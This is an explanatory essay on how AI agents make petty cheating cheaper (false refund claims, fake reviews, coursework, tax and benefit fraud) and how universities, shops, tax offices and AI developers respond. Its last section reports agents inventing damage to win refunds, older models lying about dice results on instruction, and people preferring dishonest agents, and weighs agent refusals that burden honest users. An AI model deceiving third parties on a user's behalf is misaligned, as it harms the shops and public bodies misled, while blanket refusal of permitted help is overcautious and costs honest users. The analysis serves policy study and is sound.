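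The objection doesn't apply to the Brown midterm, which was closed-book and required students to sign an integrity pledge. Even if a lecturer lets everyone use an agent, so that nobody has lied, the marks still don't show who understands the subject when the agent writes all the essays.

Others blame the assignments, arguing that work an agent can do is no longer worth setting. This is sometimes true. If graduates will use AI to write routine code, a university may not need to spend a term teaching all of them to write it by hand. But homework is often worth doing for the practice, even if nobody needs the answer. Kästner redesigned most of his assessments, although what he wanted students to learn had barely changed.

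A lecturer can also count homework less, or not at all. Serrano will give it no weight from the next academic year, and one of his colleagues has reduced its share of the grade. Under the decision rule, this cuts the gain from cheating instead of raising the risk, so it works even if the lecturer catches nobody. However, it gives students less reason to do the work honestly. MIT warns that students may then put less effort into the long, difficult problems that prepare them for exams.

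### What supervised exams cost

A supervised written exam is cheap. Suppose 170 students, the most that Kästner usually teaches at once, take a three-hour exam with five people watching. At $30 an hour, the 15 hours of supervision cost $450, or less than $3 a student. Marking adds no cost, because a take-home exam would need marking too.

Oral exams take far more staff time. If each exam lasts 20 minutes and the examiner needs another ten to write up the result, examining 170 students takes 85 hours. At the same wage, that costs $2,550 per round, or $15 a student. This is small compared with American tuition fees, but the hours may be hard to find. A teaching assistant with ten hours a week available would need more than eight weeks to finish one round. MIT expects oral exams and similar methods to require more teaching assistants and class time, and raises the possibility of smaller classes.

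The larger drawback of written exams may be that they don't test longer work. A student has three hours in an exam room but might spend three weeks on a research essay, which is closer to what many employers want. The committee at MIT worries that relying on exams would change what an MIT degree certifies, from the ability to solve hard problems independently to the ability to do well on paper exams. Kästner says some of his own changes, which rely on exams and conversations with teaching assistants, go against research on good teaching.

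Some universities have decided that supervising exams is worth the drawbacks. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put a supervisor in every exam room, ending a 133-year-old tradition of trusting students to take exams unsupervised. Supervision makes cheating harder and riskier than it is at home, but it doesn't stop everyone. Svrluga reports that students can now buy calculators and glasses with built-in cameras and AI.

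Online universities have fewer options, because many of their students live too far away to come in for an exam. These students are often the ones who most need proof that they did their own work. The universities could pay for local exam centres or watch students through a webcam. MIT found that current software for locking down students' computers during exams is unreliable and feels like surveillance. European Union law classes AI systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*).

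## Making false claims harder to submit

A supervised exam prevents most cheating, so the university has fewer students to catch. Shops, tax offices and benefit agencies can also try to stop false claims before anyone submits them. Under the decision rule, a person cheats when g > e + m + pF. An institution can get the answer from somebody else, which makes lying pointless, raise the effort e in a way that an agent can't undo, or make claimants put money at stake. Each method also burdens honest people.

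### Wages, cash and third-party reporting

American employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. According to Johnson, people fail to declare 1% of those wages, compared with about 55% of income that is subject to little or no such reporting.

A third party can help check a claim only if it knows the truth and gains nothing from the lie. An employer has no reason to help an employee hide her salary, since wages reduce its taxable profit. A householder who paid a decorator $600 in cash is less reliable, because he can't deduct the bill and may have got a discount for paying in cash.

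The American figures don't prove that reporting makes people honest, because people who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studies the question with a field experiment in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly checked a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. People had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, total evasion was around 2%.

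Sex, age and church membership predicted evasion far less well than having income that no third party reported. Danes seem to pay their taxes largely because they have few chances to evade them. The experiment didn't assign third-party reporting at random, so some of the difference in evasion could reflect differences between the people who earn each kind of income. Even when no third party reported their income, people declared more than half of what they could have hidden, which fits the laboratory evidence that many people dislike lying.

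The following year, the researchers sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves of the sample. Some employees learned that they would certainly be audited, and others that the chance was one in two. The letters made people declare more self-reported income, where they have a chance to cheat, and the certain audit had the larger effect. People who had been audited the year before also declared more.

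The Danish data are much older than AI agents, but agents shouldn't weaken this kind of check much. An agent can write a better explanation for a missing salary, but it can't change what the employer reported. It can still lie elsewhere on the same return. For example, if the decorator's business customers report everything they paid him, an invented $600 van repair saves him as much tax as hiding the cash job did.

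Many claims have no independent witness. A courier can confirm that a parcel arrived, but not that the lamp inside worked. Nobody else can say how much a claimant's back hurts. Britain's DWP gets data on employees' earnings from the tax authority, but according to DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), it has no timely source for savings or time spent abroad. Banks could supply data on both. No organisation records who sleeps in a claimant's home, and doing so would require surveillance that few people would accept for the sake of accurate benefit payments.

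### Identity checks and limits per person

An identity check shows who is making a claim, but not whether it is true. It mainly stops one person from posing as many. Suppose 360 shoppers file one false claim each, and another ten have agents open new accounts and file 20 each. The shop receives 560 false claims. If it verifies identities and allows two refunds per person a year, it receives 380. All 370 shoppers still cheat, and an honest customer who has problems with three parcels in a year is refunded for only two.

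Identity checks also make penalties more effective. Closing a cheat's $60 account doesn't penalize her if she can open another one for free. If the shop catches a quarter of false $40 claims, the expected penalty is $25 if she can't replace the account, compared with $10 if she can. At the 2% detection rate in the original lamp example, identity checks add only $1.20 to the expected penalty, so they do little for a shop that rarely catches false claims.

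An agent can't easily invent a verified person, but its user can verify herself once and let it file claims in her name. The evidence that limits on claims per person would help comes mostly from individual cases, such as the man in Hunan who claimed more than 100 refunds for rotten fruit. If he spread his claims over many shops, the shops would have had to share his identity to notice the pattern, which raises a privacy problem. A national identity system could make such checks cheaper, but Britain won't have one soon. *Unfunded Digital ID will not free up new cash* (Koopman and Armstrong, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, decided to scrap the government's digital ID scheme.

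### Reviews from people who bought the product

A site that accepts reviews only from verified buyers adds a cost that agents can't reduce. In the earlier example, a seller needed about 286 false reviews to raise a bad kettle's displayed rating from 4.2 to 4.3, which brought in 100 more buyers. At a profit of $15 per kettle, those buyers are worth $1,500. If anyone can post and an agent writes each review for ten cents, the reviews cost about $29. If each reviewer has to buy a kettle and the seller refunds the price, the seller gives away 286 kettles that cost $15 each to make, or $4,290, so the scheme loses money.

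The economists Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier published the best-known test of this rule in 2014. They compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Small independent hotels, which had more to gain from faking than branded chains, had relatively more favourable reviews on TripAdvisor. Hotels near small independents had relatively more unfavourable ones. These differences are hard to explain unless TripAdvisor attracted more fakes than Expedia, though the comparison doesn't identify individual fake reviews.

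The rule is weaker for new products. A single false review can visibly raise the rating of a kettle with six reviews and costs the seller only one kettle. That helps explain why the Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook were willing to refund them. The rule also doesn't stop a real buyer from lying about a shop that refused her a refund, and it prevents honest people who received the product as a gift from reviewing it.

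### Fees and deposits

Once an agent does the work, the shopper with the undamaged $40 lamp faces total costs of $28, so she is $12 better off if she cheats. A non-refundable fee of just over $12 would stop her, and an agent could not reduce it. But the shop's 5,000 honest claimants would pay about $60,000 in total, while the 370 false refunds cost the shop only $14,800.

A refundable deposit seems fairer, since people lose it only if the shop rejects their claim as false. The deposit needed depends on how often the shop catches cheats. At a 2% detection rate, it would have to exceed $600 to deter her. If the shop caught 10% of false claims, the expected penalty she already faces would rise to $10, and a deposit of just over $40 would be enough. An honest customer with a 1% chance of a wrongful rejection would then lose 40 cents on average, instead of $6 with the larger deposit. She would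 still have to go without the $40 until the shop decided, which some people can't afford to do.

Evidence from Britain's employment tribunals suggests that large fees are bad at separating good claims from bad ones. From July 2013, someone who claimed unfair dismissal had to pay up to £1,200 to get a full hearing. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds. If the fees had mainly deterred weak or invented claims, a larger share of the remaining claims should have succeeded. When the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017, it observed that the share had fallen. Some employers may have waited to see whether a worker would pay before offering to settle, which would also have changed the mix of cases heard. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that fees deter mainly bad claims.

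Very small fees make more sense for deterring bulk messages. At ten cents per message, a person who writes to a court or a shop twice a year pays 20 cents, while someone whose agent sends 10,000 messages pays $1,000. Such a fee would do almost nothing about petty dishonesty, where each person tells one or two lies.

### How inconvenience screens applicants

Some economists have defended inconvenience as a way of getting help to the people who need it most. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, called such burdens "ordeals". Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples. Nobody benefits directly from the hours that applicants spend on a form, but the burden can still be useful if the people who need help least decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

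In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another would gain 10. An ordeal that lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person but not the first. The first still gains 89 units, and the money saved can go to people who need it more.

Suppose Rosa is the person who would gain 100 and Tom the one who would gain 10. An agent that does nine-tenths of the work reduces Tom's burden to 1.1 units, so he applies as well. To deter him, the office would have to raise the form's total burden above 100 units, so that his tenth of the work exceeded 10. If Rosa has no agent, that would deter her too, so no form can screen out Tom without also screening out Rosa. Even a burden of 95 units, which would leave Rosa with only 5 of the 100 she stands to gain, would leave Tom with 9.5 units of work, and he would still apply.

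This reverses Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition for a good ordeal, which is that it must burden impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to help. The Texas property tax experiment gives some reason to expect the reversal, since the chatbot seemed to help less-educated owners least, though the sample was too small to be sure.

Ordeals have improved targeting in at least one large trial. A team including Purnamasari and Wai-Poi compared Indonesian villages where households had to apply for a cash programme with villages that enrolled qualifying households automatically. Recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply. But when the researchers increased the burden, for instance by making people travel further, fewer people applied and targeting was no better. Their model suggests that better-off households mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the programme's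 asset test.

So the small cost worked largely because applicants also had to pass a test. A family with a 5% chance of passing won't make a $10 trip for a $100 payment, because the expected payment is only $5. But it might well have an agent apply if that cost only 50 cents. The office would then have to test many more people who don't qualify, even if they all filled in the form honestly.

Other evidence suggests that burdens often exclude the wrong people. In a 2019 paper, the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li reported that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The people who gave up were therefore more likely than the average applicant to have qualified. The effects were largest for people with little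 education and those with moderately severe conditions. AI agents could provide some of the help those offices gave, so an agency that tries to keep agents out may repeat the harm.

Some ordeals would still burden claimants who use AI agents, because the claimants have to turn up in person. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested that menial work could deter impostors, who would lose time they could spend earning undeclared income. Critics cited in the *Symposium ethics of economic ordeals* object that such requirements humiliate people who are entitled to the benefit. The requirements are also hardest on people who are ill or look after a child.

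### Giving people a lamp instead of money

Nichols and Zeckhauser also proposed changing what people receive, which agents can do much less to undermine. In their example, the government pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000. The intended recipients spend $2,000 of their money on basic housing, but some recipients secretly earn another $9,000 and live somewhere better. If the government instead provides $2,000 worth of basic housing and $3,000 in cash, the honest recipients are no worse off. The impostors get a flat they don't want, and although an agent can fill in the housing application for them, it can't make the flat worth more to them.

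The same idea works for some refund claims. If the shop replaces broken lamps instead of refunding them, an honest customer gets the working lamp she paid for, while the shopper whose lamp was never broken gets a second one. If she can sell it for $25, cheating no longer covers her $28 in costs. The shop has reduced the gain g without checking any claims. The method fails for goods that cheats can use or resell at close to full price, and it is unfair to a customer who no longer trusts the product. Providing benefits in kind has a more serious drawback, because it takes choices away from people who have few of them.

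### Bank checks on British benefit claimants

Britain has chosen to create a new third-party record for benefits. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) send banks an "eligibility verification notice". The bank must then search its customers' accounts for those that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance and show signs of a possible overpayment. These signs include savings above £16,000, the usual upper limit for Universal Credit, and more time abroad than the rules allow.

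The bank sends DWP the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account matched. The Act prohibits DWP from asking for transactions, so it doesn't learn where anyone shops. DWP also can't use a notice to ask about a named person, because it may not give the bank any personal data. An official has to look into each match before changing anybody's benefit.

On 2 November 2026 a minister confirmed that DWP had issued its first notice but wouldn't say which bank had received it, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A week later the checks were still in a "test-and-learn phase", according to another UK Parliament answer, so there are no results yet. The projected savings are £1.2 billion over five years, an average of £240 million a year, or about 2.4% of what DWP overpaid in 2025–26. DWP can't say how much of the saving would come from fraud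 and how much from honest mistakes, according to a further UK Parliament answer.

The savings are small partly because bank balances don't show a live-in partner or a cash job. The search also covers only accounts at the bank where the benefit is paid, as Big Brother Watch's *What do the Government’s bank spying powers mean for me?* (2025) explains, so it misses money held elsewhere.

The privacy group Big Brother Watch campaigned against the powers and calls them "suspicionless mass surveillance". Banks have to search the accounts of everyone on these benefits, including the great majority whom nobody suspects. The group also objects that DWP won't publish its full list of warning signs, and expects disabled people, carers, older people and the poor to suffer most from mistakes.

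Searching the accounts of people who aren't under suspicion can't be a decisive objection by itself, because employers also report everybody's wages to the tax office without suspecting them. But a salary is usually the figure the tax office needs, while a bank balance may be a poor guide to what a claimant is owed. Citizens Advice Scotland (2026) points out that benefit rules ignore some savings, and that banks have no clear way to exclude those savings from the search. A bank may also report a woman who receives her disabled brother's benefit on his behalf, because of her own savings.

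If 1,000 of a bank's customers match the £16,000 sign and 300 of them have money that the rules ignore, DWP will have 300 honest people to question, even if the bank's figures are accurate. Robodebt also started from real income records and drew false conclusions from them. To help prevent a repeat, Big Brother Watch won a concession that requires an investigator to consider other information as well. This protects claimants only if investigators have time to do it properly and claimants can explain the money before their payments stop.

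Asking claimants for bank statements isn't necessarily more private than getting data from their banks. Grice (2026) reported in *Pensioners to hand over bank statements in government benefits crackdown* that in August 2026 DWP was preparing to ask pensioners for statements when it reviewed their Pension Credit. A statement can show an official every purchase a pensioner has made, which a bank's reply to a notice doesn't. Pensioners also have to spend time finding their statements, and a dishonest claimant could alter one with AI before sending it. A notice intrudes less on each person but affects far more people. For a fact as simple as a savings balance, a notice is probably better, provided that DWP publishes how often its matches are wrong.

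Checking savings before the first payment would prevent more debt than searching accounts that already receive benefits. *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. On the day it was published, a minister told Parliament that the bank checks were still in testing, so the two measures seem to be separate. Without the dropped plan, an applicant with £20,000 in the bank can still claim to have less, and DWP may find out only after it has started paying her.

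## What the developers of AI agents can refuse, record or allow

An applicant for Universal Credit who has £20,000 in savings can ask an AI agent to fill in the form. If the agent can open her bank statements, it has evidence that the benefit office lacks, and its developer could train it not to enter a false balance. Most small claims are harder to check because the agent has nothing to compare them with. A shopper who wants a refund for a broken mug may send the same message whether or not the mug is broken, and the agent can't inspect it. A photo isn't proof, since she may have made it with another AI tool. An agent that refused everyone who might be lying would mostly refuse honest people.

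### One request and three answers

Suppose 1,000 people send an agent the same message: "The mug I ordered is no good. Please get my $20 back." For 800 of them, the mug arrived in pieces. The other 200 have an intact mug they no longer want, and the shop refunds only damaged goods.

If the agent complies, it tells the shop that every mug arrived broken, because that reason earns a refund. It files 200 false claims, although none of the 200 people told it to lie.

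The agent could instead ask what is wrong with the mug. Suppose half of the 200 admit that nothing is wrong and the other half say it is broken, so the agent files 100 false claims. If the honest customers take ten seconds each to answer and value their time at $30 an hour, the question costs them about $67 in total.

If the agent refuses to help, perhaps 40 of the 200 write a false claim themselves and the rest give up. But the 800 honest customers also have to write their own claims. At ten minutes each, that takes $4,000 worth of their time, and any who give up lose their $20.

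| Agent's answer | False claims | Paid out on false claims | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 200 | $4,000 | none |
| Ask what is wrong | 100 | $2,000 | about $67 |
| Refuse | 40 | $800 | $4,000 |

Refusing instead of asking stops another 60 false claims, worth $1,200, but costs honest customers more than three times as much. The comparison depends on how many people would lie when asked directly. The dice experiments suggest that fewer people cheat when they have to spell out the lie, so asking probably prevents some false claims. The agent could also warn users about the penalties for a false claim, as the letters to insurance policyholders did.

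### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to the second answer. By default, a model should not mislead its user or anyone else, either by stating something false or by withholding something important. A user can override this default only with an explicit instruction. "Get me as much back as you can" isn't an explicit instruction to mislead, so the agent shouldn't invent damage.

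If a user explicitly tells the model to lie to the shop, a stronger rule applies, which users can't override. The model should refuse to help once a user has indicated that she intends something illicit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, then offer other help, such as with appealing the insurer's decision. It is less clear whether this rule covers coursework, because a student who hands in an AI's essay usually breaks a university's rules, not the law.

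When a user's intentions are unclear, OpenAI wants the model to assume the best and help. The model must never ask about the user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, an agent handling a complaint about a mug should be able to ask what is wrong with it, because the shop needs to know. It should not ask whether the user is trying to cheat the shop, and a dishonest user would say no anyway.

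These rules should prevent an agent from lying for a user who is vague or admits the claim is false. They don't stop a shopper from telling the agent that an intact mug is broken, but she then has to lie herself and loses the deniability of a vague instruction. If models followed the rules reliably, delegation would still save cheats effort but would do much less to ease their consciences. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document intends, and its older models usually lied about dice when told to. The company revised the document in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on lying or illicit behaviour.

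Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that relies more on explanation than on fixed rules. Claude is meant to be honest with everyone it deals with and to act like a conscientious professional, who wouldn't deceive others for a client. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that the constitution has a few "hard constraints" that nobody can switch off, while customers can adjust other behaviour. These constraints cover extreme harms such as biological weapons, so Claude has to use its judgement about a shopper's false refund claim. Its own honesty is most clearly at stake when it contacts the shop itself, rather than drafting a message for the shopper to send as her own statement.

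Usage policies bind customers instead of models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans fake reviews, falsified financial records and submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". It also makes users responsible for what their agents do through a browser or other tools. Anthropic can warn or cut off people who break these rules, but only if it detects the violation. OpenAI deals with spam and scams mainly outside the model, because whether a text is spam or part of a scam depends on how people use it.

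Anthropic has stricter requirements for some high-stakes uses. A qualified person must review any tax return that Claude prepares. A firm with clients can meet this requirement more easily than a decorator who uses Claude on his own and has no accountant. A company that uses Claude to judge insurance claims must have a qualified person review any refusal, but it can pay a claim in full without review. The same rule applies to government benefits. This should help prevent another Robodebt, though it also makes a doubtful claim easier to approve than to reject.

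### One answer for everyone who asks

A model gives much the same answer to everyone who sends the same message, so its developer is in effect choosing a policy. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a request and consider which response would be best overall. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to grant even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small.

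Applied to the mugs, helping everyone is better than refusing everyone if

(1 − q)b > qdh,

where q is the share of senders who would make a false claim, b is what the help is worth to an honest sender, d is the share of false claims that a refusal would prevent, and h is the harm each one does. Here q is 20%, b is $5 and d is 80%, so refusing is better only if each false claim does more than $25 of harm. The refund itself is only $20, and most of that is a transfer.

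Multiplying the number of users by a thousand doesn't change the result, because both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor. An agent's popularity is therefore not a reason to refuse unless the harm per claim rises with the number of claims. In the earlier lamp example, 140 extra false claims led the shop to adopt a postage rule that cost its 5,000 honest claimants $30,000, or about $214 for each extra claim. Any one of the 140 cheats can argue that the shop would probably have changed its rule without her, but a developer whose agent wrote all 140 claims can't, so it shouldn't treat the request as harmless just because each lie is small.

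Even then, refusing may be the wrong remedy. If all 5,000 honest customers used the agent and it refused them, writing their own claims would cost them $25,000, nearly as much as the $30,000 cost of the postage rule. If the agent instead asked each of them what was wrong, the total cost would be about $420. Asking would also avoid the $30,000 if it kept false claims below the level at which the shop changes its rule.

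### Confirmations and logs

An agent could also ask its user to confirm the facts a payment depends on before it submits a claim. A dishonest user would find it harder to approve "The mug arrived broken" than "Submit claim?" But in the dial experiment, putting the word "cheating" on the label reduced dishonesty, while showing a preview of the false reports didn't, so the wording of the confirmation may matter more than the information in it. OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation too often can teach people to approve everything automatically.

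OpenAI wants an agent and its user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, including which tools it can use, how much it can spend and when it has to stop. The agent should record this agreement in a form that the company can audit. It may not deceive unless the instructions explicitly authorise it.

Logs could help auditors tell a lie from an honest mistake. An agent preparing the decorator's tax return might find a $600 deposit in his bank statement and ask him whether it is income. If he replies "leave it out", the log is good evidence of dishonesty, but if the agent never asks, the log shows only that the return left out the deposit.

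Better evidence does little to deter people who are unlikely to face an audit. The usual US penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax for negligence and 75% for fraud. The decorator saves $150, so proof of intent would raise his penalty from $30 to $112.50. With one audit for every 530 returns, that adds about 16 cents to his expected penalty.

A developer's records could be more useful against people who make many false claims. If the man in Hunan had used one agent for his 100 refunds on rotten fruit, its developer could have spotted the pattern even if he had spread the claims over many shops. But looking for such patterns means searching the private conversations of honest users too. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality. Its staff may refer cases to the police after human review, but only where they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk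 to public safety. A false refund claim is neither, so a user who makes one is unlikely to lose more than her account.

### Agents that identify themselves

Shops and government offices might treat claims differently if they knew which agent had sent them. Ao and Wu describe one standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol, which requires an agent to provide an "Agent Card" with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify that the agent refuses to lie. Anthropic requires agents that communicate with outside users to disclose that they are AI, but doesn't require them to name the model.

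A shop that knows which agent sent a claim could slow down claims from an agent known for inventing damage. It could also block all agents, which would hurt people who need help with forms. A dishonest customer can hide the agent's involvement by copying its text and sending it herself.

### Who is liable for an agent's false statement

The person who files a claim usually remains responsible for it. Americans who sign a tax return declare under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of their knowledge, even if someone else prepared it. Companies can also be held responsible for what their chatbots say. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small civil case about a company's statements to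 a customer, so it doesn't settle what happens when a customer's agent misleads a company.

Intent is the harder problem because fraud generally requires a person to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. If the shopper wrote only "get my $20 back" and the agent invented the damage, she may have to return the money without being guilty of fraud. Nobody can prosecute the agent, and its developer did not know about the claim for the mug.

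Making developers pay for every false claim would close this gap, but honest users would lose the service. Suppose a developer earns 50 cents for each mug claim. If its agent asks users what is wrong, it files 900 claims, 100 of them false, and earns $450. Repaying the false claims would cost the developer $2,000, so it would stop handling refunds. A narrower rule could make developers liable for facts their agents invent and users liable for facts they supply. The log would record who supplied each fact, and developers would have a reason to make their agents ask.

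### Whether honest agents can survive competition

A developer whose agent asks awkward questions may lose customers to one whose agent doesn't. OpenAI expects competition to hurt developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users. But people may prefer to deal with someone whose agent can't cheat them, which would give users a reason to choose such an agent.

Ao and Wu examine this possibility in a model where two strangers meet once and each either cooperates or cheats. In their numerical example, the material payoffs are:

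| | Other person cooperates | Other person cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so dealing honestly with a cooperative partner is worth 6 to them and cheating one is worth only 5. They cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do the same. Nobody can see a stranger's type. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, they don't trust one another enough to cooperate, so everyone cheats and gets 1.

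Suppose people can choose an agent that cannot cheat, and others can see which agent they have chosen. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with this honest agent knows that the other side will cooperate, so she cooperates too. The first person to adopt it therefore gains 5 whenever she meets another conditional cooperator, because mutual cheating (worth 1) becomes mutual cooperation (worth 6). She loses 1 whenever she meets a selfish person, who cheats her. With 40% conditional cooperators, her average gain is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. The advantage shrinks as others adopt the agent, and adoption stops once 70% of conditional cooperators have it.

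The honest agent leaves both types materially better off, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit its users. The average payoff of selfish people rises from 1 to 2.12, while conditional cooperators' rises only to about 1.31. Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls until it reaches one in six, where adopting the honest agent no longer brings a gain. Demand for it disappears and everyone cheats again. If the agent had never existed, both types would have kept earning 1 and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

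Two changes to the assumptions move this end point slightly. If people can see a stranger's agent only 80% of the time, the honest agent is less attractive and the decline stops at about 21%. If the honest agent's restriction fails 5% of the time, the agent is a little more attractive because its users can occasionally cheat, and the decline continues to about 16%.

Demand disappears only as fast as people's preferences change, which could take generations, so this isn't a forecast for the next few years. The model also fits some kinds of petty dishonesty badly. Two strangers trading second-hand goods can cheat each other, but a shopper with an honest agent isn't exploited by other people's false refund claims and only gives up the $20 she could have gained by lying.

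The outcome can be much better if people are free to walk away. Suppose everyone has the honest agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish person who switched to an unrestricted agent would find no partners, so he keeps the honest one. Both types earn 3, and conditional cooperators no longer decline. But the model also has stable outcomes in which selfish people still do better, and it doesn't determine which outcome would arise.

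A shop could try something similar by immediately refunding claims from agents that never invent facts and refusing the rest. It would need a reliable way to verify those agents, which an Agent Card doesn't provide. Even a verified agent could only guarantee that it had passed on what the shopper told it, since it couldn't inspect the mug either. A benefit office generally can't refuse to deal with people who use the wrong agent or none at all.

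### Open models and default settings

People can also download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run it without the developer's supervision. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi quotes a critic, Michael Roe, who argued that open models had already made most of OpenAI's rules obsolete because everyone now had models that would tell them whatever they asked for. Thezvi disagreed, partly because he thought people exaggerated how close open models were to the best closed ones. That gap matters for dangerous research but much less for petty dishonesty, because inventing a café review doesn't require the most capable model.

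Most people probably use whatever agent comes with their phone, browser or office software. Those who would cheat only because an agent made it easy are also the most likely to stay with the default. In the lamp example, the 140 extra cheats had been honest because a false claim took half an hour of work. If the default agents refused to invent damage, few of these people would spend an hour setting up another model to gain $40.

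That protection would weaken if someone else did the setup. A website could offer a ready-made refund agent for a dollar, or a popular shopping app could switch to a more compliant model. When researchers let people choose freely among agents, people preferred the dishonest ones. Default settings therefore work best while switching is inconvenient, and a company can make money by making it easier.
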